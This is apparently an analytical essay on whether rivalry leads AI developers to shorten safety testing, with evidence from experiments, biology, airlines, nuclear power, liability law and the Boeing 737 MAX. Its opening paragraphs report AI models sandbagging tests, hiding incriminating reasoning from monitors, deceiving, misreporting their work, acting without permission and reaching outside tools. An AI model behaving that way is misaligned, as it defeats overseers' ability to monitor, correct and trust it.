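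Two days before the launch, OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke safety rules less often overall. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best model. A wish to overtake Anthropic may have affected the release date, but no public document or witness says that it did.

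OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of restraint. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". OpenAI followed Astra with two more models, Sol and Luna, within the same month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

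The problems appeared in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. A company that always put speed first would have released the model with a warning, or tested it too loosely to find the faults.

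But the choice may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Business customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI might have lost money by selling it. The company also still had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* noted, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improved model. The episode shows that a test result can stop a launch at OpenAI when the fault also makes the product worse, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the fault hurt only people other than customers.

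OpenAI may also have been cautious in order to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused in August. He also expected market pressures to help determine how long such efforts lasted. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said pausing training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage. That supports the view that rivalry makes caution harder, and shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some disadvantage.

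### Other reasons for shorter tests

Automation could shorten testing without making it worse. A computer can try thousands of attacks on a model overnight, while a team of experts might need months. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is therefore reasonable for tests that the company still runs, but it doesn't explain omitted tests, such as the fine-tuning that the company reportedly did only on older models. Automated tests are also best at finding faults that somebody has already thought of, so they might miss abilities like the worrying ones that experts found in GPT-4 after two months.

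Tests may also be shorter because updates are smaller. METR spent 7 days on GPT-4.5, 15 on o3 and o4-mini, 21 on GPT-5 and 14 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a total of 57 days on OpenAI's models in 2025. If each model closely resembles the last, testers can build on what they learned before, and a short test of each may be enough. GPT-6.1 Astra shows the risk of relying on this. Its name suggests a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model to date, but the new version was more deceptive.

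Computing power was scarce in 2026, and testers need the same chips that serve customers and train new models. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that after Astra's launch OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. Scarcity can explain why testers share a slow connection, but rivalry may still be partly to blame, because the company decides how to divide its chips and competition for customers makes it harder to spare them for testers.

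A shortage can also reduce what a company loses by delaying a new model, because it gains little from attracting customers it can't serve. This might partly explain why OpenAI was able to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, although it is unclear whether the shortage lasted until the end of September.

Finally, there may be too few testers. In February 2025 METR tested both GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, spending about a week on each. If several developers launch in the same month, each may get less of the testers' time even if none is rushing. Good tests are also becoming more expensive to build. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

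### Data that could identify the cause

So far, only allegations publicly link a specific dropped test to a specific rival's launch. But the possible causes of a dropped test should each leave different evidence, which companies' internal records could reveal.

| Main cause | Tests the developer planned | When testing time falls | Serious faults found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Some dropped or cut short | When a rival is about to launch | More than before |
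| Automation | All run, in fewer days | When new tools arrive | No more than before, if the tools are good |
| Smaller updates | Fewer from the start | When the model has changed little | No more than before, if the updates really are small |
| Scarce computing power | Run on fewer cases | When demand from customers or training is high | More than before |
| Too few testers | Some dropped or never started | When several developers launch together | More than before |

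The most useful record would be a developer's list of planned tests and provisional launch date, written before it knew when its rivals would launch. Researchers could then see whether the date moved after news from a competitor, and which tests the developer dropped as a result. Surprise launches by rivals would be the most informative, because developers often know roughly when a rival will launch and may plan a short testing period from the start.

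A simple comparison of average testing times could mislead. Suppose a developer normally tests minor updates for 8 days and major ones for 20, but cuts these to 7 and 18 days when a rival is about to launch. If eight of its ten launches near a rival's are minor updates, the ten average 9.2 days of testing. If only three of its other ten launches are minor, those ten average 16.4 days. The gap is 7.2 days, even though the developer cut only one or two days from any launch because of a rival. Researchers would therefore need to compare updates of similar size and know how much computing power the testers had.

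The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could collect some of this information if the company shows them its plans as well as its models. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require similar records from OpenAI's competitors. Lawsuits may be another way to get such records, since a court can order a company to hand over the messages in which executives chose a launch date.

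## What experiments and other fields show about rivalry and care

For now, the closest evidence on how a rival's launch changes an AI developer's testing comes from a game played for money, a branch of biology, airlines and nuclear power, where researchers can observe both competition and care. Company records might one day show this directly.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play companies in a technology race, and 340 of them finished. They played in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

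Players earned 1 unit each in a round if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end also won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

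These are a player's average earnings in a nine-round race under those rules, in units:

| The player's moves | The rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| One unsafe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All safe | All unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

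One unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and in a nine-round race that move carries at most a 10% chance of a setback. The maximum risk therefore matters very little to a player who only wants a narrow lead, but a great deal to one who always plays unsafe.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two higher risks. The sample was large enough to make a big effect unlikely, but the published figures are still consistent with a fall in unsafe play of about five percentage points. In the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment, by contrast, unsafe play at the main setting drops from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%.

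The higher rate in the 10% group is less reliable. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

### What the players responded to

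The researchers then looked for patterns that they hadn't predicted. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their rival had made one. If a player has just played safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe next, an unsafe move by the rival is associated with a chance of about 65% in the main analysis. In the analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the chance is only 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

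The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move than players who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to make another.

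The setback works much like a private sanction. In the 60% group, a winner who had played unsafe at the average rate faced a 33% chance of losing everything. In the 90% group that chance was 51%, yet players in the two groups behaved alike. Increasing a sanction that is already substantial may therefore do little while the prize is still within reach. If players do copy each other's unsafe moves, a sanction that restrains one would also give the other less reason to take risks.

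The game differs greatly from a decision about releasing an AI model. In a typical race, a player could lose at most about £2.40, and someone who stood to lose a company might care much more about the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked nothing by playing unsafe unless they went on to win, whereas a fine for skipping a safety test would also apply to a developer that skipped it and came second. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have been unsafe alone, especially as unsafe moves also paid more in each round. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

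### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. It was 56% for human players.

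Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models were unsafe over whole races at each level of risk. Each figure for a model comes from ten races. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
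| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk to themselves rose, while the two OpenAI models didn't respond consistently. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, making unsafe decisions nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Adding rivals had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time in races of three, 27% in races of four and 22% in races of five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually meant less safety, but these races are a poor test of that result because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

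Small changes in the instructions could matter more than the sanction. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as eager to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also have misunderstood the game. In the researchers' comprehension test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison might have done better, but their choices are still weak evidence of how an executive would respond to a rival or a fine.

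### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Taking more time usually produces a better model, but another team may publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to study whether competition makes people rush, because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records both the dates and the quality of the work.

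Hill and Stein examined 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They measured speed by the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. They measured quality by combining three standard scores: how detailed the data is, how well the model predicts data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its chemical bonds have implausible angles. They counted a project as a race if a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure came out.

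Scientists decide how much to hurry before they know whether anyone else is close, so Hill and Stein also estimated how much competition a scientist would expect. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. A protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than one at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. Scientists also finished it about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 1.8 years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

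To check whether important proteins were harder to work on, Hill and Stein took the size of the molecules into account, and the gap in quality shrank by only a tenth. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less to gain from being first. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did worse work on the most promising ones.

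This comparison suggests that competition caused about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation loss in quality and saved just over four months. The rest of the loss also appeared in the structural genomics groups, and may reflect harder proteins or some competition among those groups.

The most direct comparison gives less support to the idea that competition lowers quality. Projects that turned out to be races took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor guide to the competition that scientists feared. They therefore compared work on human proteins, which attract more interest because of their medical uses, with work on proteins from other organisms. Projects on human proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, yet their quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. Competition can explain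 that gap only if scientists working on human proteins felt much more threatened than the small difference in observed races suggests.

A survey experiment makes this more plausible. Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields how they would handle an imaginary project, and randomly varied how competitive it sounded. Those who thought they faced strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Such answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but here the researchers controlled the amount of competition.

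The prize for being first does not have to be enormous to have this effect. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners.

Later teams usually repaired the damage by solving the same protein structure again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 each time. An AI developer can often fix a rushed model too, but if the model has already helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the fix won't undo the harm to the victims.

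### Airlines under financial pressure

Rivalry could also reduce care by leaving a company short of money. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among smaller companies. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its profits in the previous year, because accidents reduce profits. Rose also adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and conditions such as Alaskan weather.

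This link could have several causes. An airline that can't borrow may put off maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy, like the judgment-proof developer, has little left to lose in an accident. Passengers and insurers may be unable to punish a careless airline because they know less about its safety than it does. Poor management could also cause both the losses and the accidents.

Rose doesn't treat the finding as an argument for or against deregulation, since that would require knowing how much deregulation reduced profits. For the same reason, the finding is indirect evidence about rivalry. A leading AI developer may face intense competition and have plenty of money, while a small one may be running out of money in a market with few rivals.

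Later evidence complicates the link between airlines' profits and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, which were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. One explanation is that airlines are most tempted to make a small cut in safety spending when it could decide whether they hit a target. If so, an AI developer might be most tempted to drop a test when doing so would be just enough to meet a launch date.

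### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The best evidence against a simple link between competition and carelessness comes from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell electricity at market prices. Utilities kept the rest and sold their electricity at prices set by regulators. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

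Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups before and after the sales and found that safety at the sold reactors had, if anything, improved. These reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that pointed to a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity over the same period, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

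Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can shut a reactor for weeks, and that a shutdown hurts owners more when they sell their power at market prices. Suppose a reactor earns $360,000 a day after running costs. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $10.8 million. If $2 million of extra maintenance cut the chance of such a shutdown by 25 percentage points, it would save the owner $2.7 million on average, so the owner would pay for it. A utility that could recover two-thirds of the lost income through regulated prices would save only $0.9 million, so it might not pay for the maintenance.

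The improvement is uncertain. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. But this correction doesn't show that competition made reactors more dangerous, so the fears about the sales still lack support. Catastrophes are too rare for either analysis to measure their risk directly.

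*Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, looked at American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, the review found no widespread lapses in safety after deregulation, and the long-term safety records of the airlines and railways improved. Better technology was making flying safer anyway, so the improvement may have had little to do with competition. The review also warned that rapid change, staff cuts and financial pressure could weaken safety, especially during the transition.

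### When competition makes a company more careful

Competition gave the biologists a reason to finish sooner, because a team that publishes a protein structure early can take credit from a rival. Reactor owners gain nothing comparable by generating electricity a week before another plant does, and competition instead gave them a reason to keep their reactors running.

People may rush even when others can see the faults in their work. The scientists hurried although anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, and other teams paid much of the cost of redoing the work. A reactor's owner, by contrast, loses its own income during a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent one. Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that owners would otherwise take too little care because the law limits what they must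 pay after a catastrophe. The incentive may also fail when a plant is about to close for good, because the owner has less future profit to protect.

An AI developer loses income when it has to take a model offline, just as a reactor owner does when a reactor shuts down. But the reactor owners could improve safety by spending money, while an AI developer may have to spend time. Suppose a model will earn $10 million a day until a newer one replaces it, and more testing would cut the chance of a 60-day withdrawal by 10 percentage points. The testing would save six days of income on average, or $60 million. If it costs $40 million and doesn't delay the launch, the developer will pay for it. If the model earned only $5 million a day, the testing would save $30 million and the developer would not pay for it. A more valuable product therefore makes the developer more careful, as in Hausman's explanation.

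Now suppose that the testing costs nothing but delays the launch by 14 days. The developer would give up 14 days of income to save six, so it skips the testing whether the model earns $5 million a day or $50 million. If a regulator would keep an unsafe model off the market for 180 days instead of 60, testing would save 18 days of income and the developer would wait. But if launching first were worth another ten days of income, the developer would give up 24 days of income by waiting, so it would again release early.

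The regulator in this example also has to find the fault in time. Aviation regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX only after a second fatal crash.

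## What fines and liability did in other dangerous industries

A penalty can change how carefully a company works, when it launches a product, or whether it launches one at all. Most research on penalties is about care, because violations, leaks and injuries are fairly easy to count. Very little of it is about launches. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, and Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied new products directly, but neither measured how long companies tested a product before selling it. The evidence that penalties would delay a rushed AI release is therefore mostly indirect.

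### Fines for pollution

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sharply raised its penalties for breaking hazardous waste rules. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) found that violations became less common afterwards, as Becker's reasoning predicts. But the effect of the increase is hard to evaluate because it applied nationwide. Few similar facilities stayed under the old penalties for comparison, and other changes around 1991 could have contributed to the decline.

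Researchers also know whether a facility complied only if someone inspected it, and inspectors tend to visit the places they suspect. Stafford (2003), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of State Regulation and Enforcement of Hazardous Waste*, tried to correct for this by estimating the chances of inspection and violation together, using data on 8,000 facilities. States that adopted strict liability had fewer Class 1 violations, the most serious kind, but Stafford found no such effect on lesser ones. This would make sense if liability makes companies worry mainly about faults that could hurt someone, but the states that adopted it may also have differed in other ways.

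In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research and concluded that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The effect on emissions matters because a company could satisfy inspectors by tidying its paperwork while polluting as before. Alm and Shimshack's later survey, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, also found that inspections and sanctions deter polluters, but that deterrence alone can't explain all of their behaviour.

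Inspections seem to reduce violations only when they lead to fines. In a 2005 study of the EPA, Shimshack and Ward found that an inspection that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while one without a fine had no detectable effect. They thought the fine had shown other companies that the regulator was serious.

Fines are often a small part of what enforcement costs a company. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reported that in fiscal year 2011, EPA enforcement made companies pay $168 million in fines and invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times as much. If a company expects to have to buy the equipment eventually, breaking the rules only delays the expense. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to run the tests it skipped, although by then it might already have beaten its rivals to market.

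### Publicity about other companies' fines

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, adopted a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, usually $40,000. It didn't tell the public about the cutoff.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff for press releases to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but newspapers are more likely to hear about it. Johnson therefore compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near offenders fined just above and just below the cutoff. A press release reduced violations by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Injuries fell too, so employers had done more than improve their records.

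Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The figure is large because a press release reaches many workplaces at once. Johnson found that similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. At that rate, an effect on 280 workplaces would equal 210 inspections. Publicity about a frontier AI developer could influence only a handful of similar companies, and they would probably hear the news anyway.

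Johnson also found that publicity led to large improvements in areas with strong unions and none where unions were weak, even though many of the workplaces that improved may not have had a union themselves. This is probably because workers used the news to demand safer conditions. AI researchers have few unions, but their employers compete to hire them, which may give them similar power.

### Oil drillers who had to post a bond

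Fines and damages do little to deter a judgment-proof company, which can't pay them. Texas tried to solve this problem in its oil and gas industry, where small operators could drill a well, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. Starting in March 2002, a 2001 law required every operator to post a bond or equivalent guarantee when it next renewed its annual licence. The last operators became subject to the rule in February 2003.

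Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could separate the effect of the bond from events such as a change in the oil price because the state, not the operator, had chosen each renewal month. Operators that already had to post a bond could be compared with others that would face the rule a few months later. The bond raised the share of operators leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and nearly all of the extra departures were among smaller ones. Boomhower's online appendix gives these percentages of operators that left, for years starting in March:

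| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The change benefited the environment. Operators that left the industry after it abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had run. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%. The blowout figure is less certain than the one for departures because it comes from comparing the whole of Texas before and after the law passed. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%.

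Small operators that stayed in business also produced about 5% less oil and gas once the bond requirement applied to them. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production that small ones gave up. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good. The requirement made operators more careful and removed some of the worst ones without shutting down the industry.

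The bonds achieved this although they covered only a small part of the possible cost. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that operators that post a bond for each well pay $2 per foot of depth, while the state estimated in 2024 that plugging a well costs about $16 per foot on average. At those rates, a 5,000-foot well would have a $10,000 bond and cost about $80,000 to plug. Such a small bond could still make a difference, partly because somebody has to agree to provide it. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their premiums on an operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, so the riskiest operators would have found cover expensive.

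Small bonds still leave the public to pay for plugging many wells. The Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, found that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, which was too little to stop operators from abandoning wells. Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged.

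### Parents freed from their subsidiaries' debts

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, had the opposite effect to the Texas law, because it let some companies avoid more of the cost of the harm they caused. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and a typical cleanup costs tens of millions of dollars. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court decided that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

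*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in areas where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in areas where courts had already taken the narrower view. It compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in the use of one chemical was unlikely to explain the result.

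Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. Their output and employment barely changed, but they made 15% to 17% fewer improvements to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was worth most.

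The ruling removed only part of the threat of liability, which may explain why the increase was no larger than 5% to 9%. Subsidiaries still had to pay as much as they could, and a parent that had run the plant itself could still be liable. The study is good evidence that companies notice who will have to pay, even when payment may be many years away. It also suggests that weaker liability can make a company less careful without increasing its output, so counting an AI developer's releases could miss much of the effect of a change in the law.

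### When lawsuits encourage new products

Viscusi and Moore found that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how large the liability is. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the price of liability insurance as a measure of the risk. Where expected liability was low to moderate, higher liability went with more new products and more research. At the average level, it raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Where liability was very high, the effect was negative, as critics of liability expect.

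A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a company expects a product to earn $100 million before liability and to incur $30 million in damages. A $15 million redesign would reduce the damages to $10 million. The company would earn $75 million with the redesign and $70 million without it, so liability leads it to make the safer product. But if damages were ten times as high in both cases, the company would lose $15 million even with the redesign, so it would drop the product.

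Companies with dangerous products may also do more research for other reasons, which a comparison between companies can't fully rule out. Changes in the law offer a better test. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examined state laws that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, for instance by capping damages. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that patents for medical devices fell by 14% where states passed such laws, and that the fall was clearest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. If liability discouraged innovation, patents should have increased instead. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit has a reason to buy a device that makes mistakes less likely, and a cap on damages weakens that reason.

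However, a patent is different from a product launch, and these laws applied to the devices' users rather than their manufacturers.

### Device makers in court

Galasso and Luo's later study comes closest to measuring the effect of liability on launches. It follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. New devices generally have to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so FDA records show when each company applied to sell each type of device. Galasso and Luo matched these applications to 37 mass lawsuits, which involved 16 of the companies and 215,483 individual claims.

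Lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was under way, the company being sued was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply to launch a new device of the same type. Other companies that made that type of device also slowed down, though by less. Launches recovered soon after the lawsuit ended. Launches of other types of device, even closely related ones, did not decline, and the companies filed as many patents as before.

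Companies in trouble may both launch fewer products and get sued more, which could make lawsuits look harmful to innovation even if they aren't. Galasso and Luo checked this by looking at differences in the number of lawsuits that had little to do with companies' plans. The FDA kept some injury reports on 100 types of device out of its public database for 20 years, and people are less likely to sue over dangers they don't know about. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling also blocked many state-law suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Both checks supported the finding that lawsuits slow launches.

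Devices that companies introduced during or after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones, with fewer reports of death and injury. Companies may have taken longer because they were testing more, or because lawsuits take up money and managers' time. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a case, because the victims can use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. Part of the 40% may therefore be a delay to safer products, which is the reverse of what liability is supposed to achieve.

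The study also measures what happens after people sue, but a penalty prevents a rushed release only if the developer fears it beforehand. The timescale suits medical devices better than AI. A company that can sell the same implant for ten years has time to learn from a seven-year lawsuit, but OpenAI released three new models in September 2026 alone.

### When somebody else pays

Liability can do more harm if it falls on a company that has little to gain from the product. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers had little to gain from the small medical market, so they withdrew from it.

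*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in medical implant innovation afterwards, but no significant change in the suppliers' patents for the plastics. The companies that lost most were therefore makers of other implants, many of which had done nothing wrong but could no longer buy their materials. Something similar could happen in AI if victims of a bankrupt app company sued the cloud provider that had rented it computers. The provider might refuse to serve a whole class of customers, including careful ones, because it couldn't tell which were careful or earned too little from them to find out.

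Liability can also affect how carefully people use a product. Since 1994, American law has protected the makers of small planes from most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used this age limit to study the effect of ending the maker's liability, and found that the planes became less likely to crash. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care once they, or their families, could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

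The finding applies narrowly. The maker of an 18-year-old plane can do little to improve it, while the pilot can check the fuel, avoid bad weather and decide not to fly. Some AI users have similar control over risk, such as a company that decides whether to let an agent make payments without approval. But people who have nothing to do with an AI system usually can't protect themselves from it, so freeing its developer from liability wouldn't make them safer.

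The same law may have affected which products reached the market. Cessna stopped making its small piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and started again after the law passed. Lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the gap, because demand for small planes had also collapsed in the early 1980s.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The statistical studies provide little evidence about companies under pressure from a close rival. Boeing was in that position when it developed the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, previously a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within six weeks Boeing formally decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead, which would take years less than developing a new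 aircraft.

The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. Originally, MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain the software. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

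A contract with Southwest Airlines added to that pressure. Boeing promised to pay Southwest $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training before switching from older 737s to the MAX. Southwest first ordered 150 planes, so Boeing risked $150 million. The clause in effect penalized caution, since Boeing stood to lose money if it told regulators about a change that made more training necessary.

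Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at nearly $19 billion, including compensation for airlines and the expense of building planes more slowly.

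In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal case by admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS and agreeing to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the families of the dead and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty of that size would deter only a company that was sure it would be caught.

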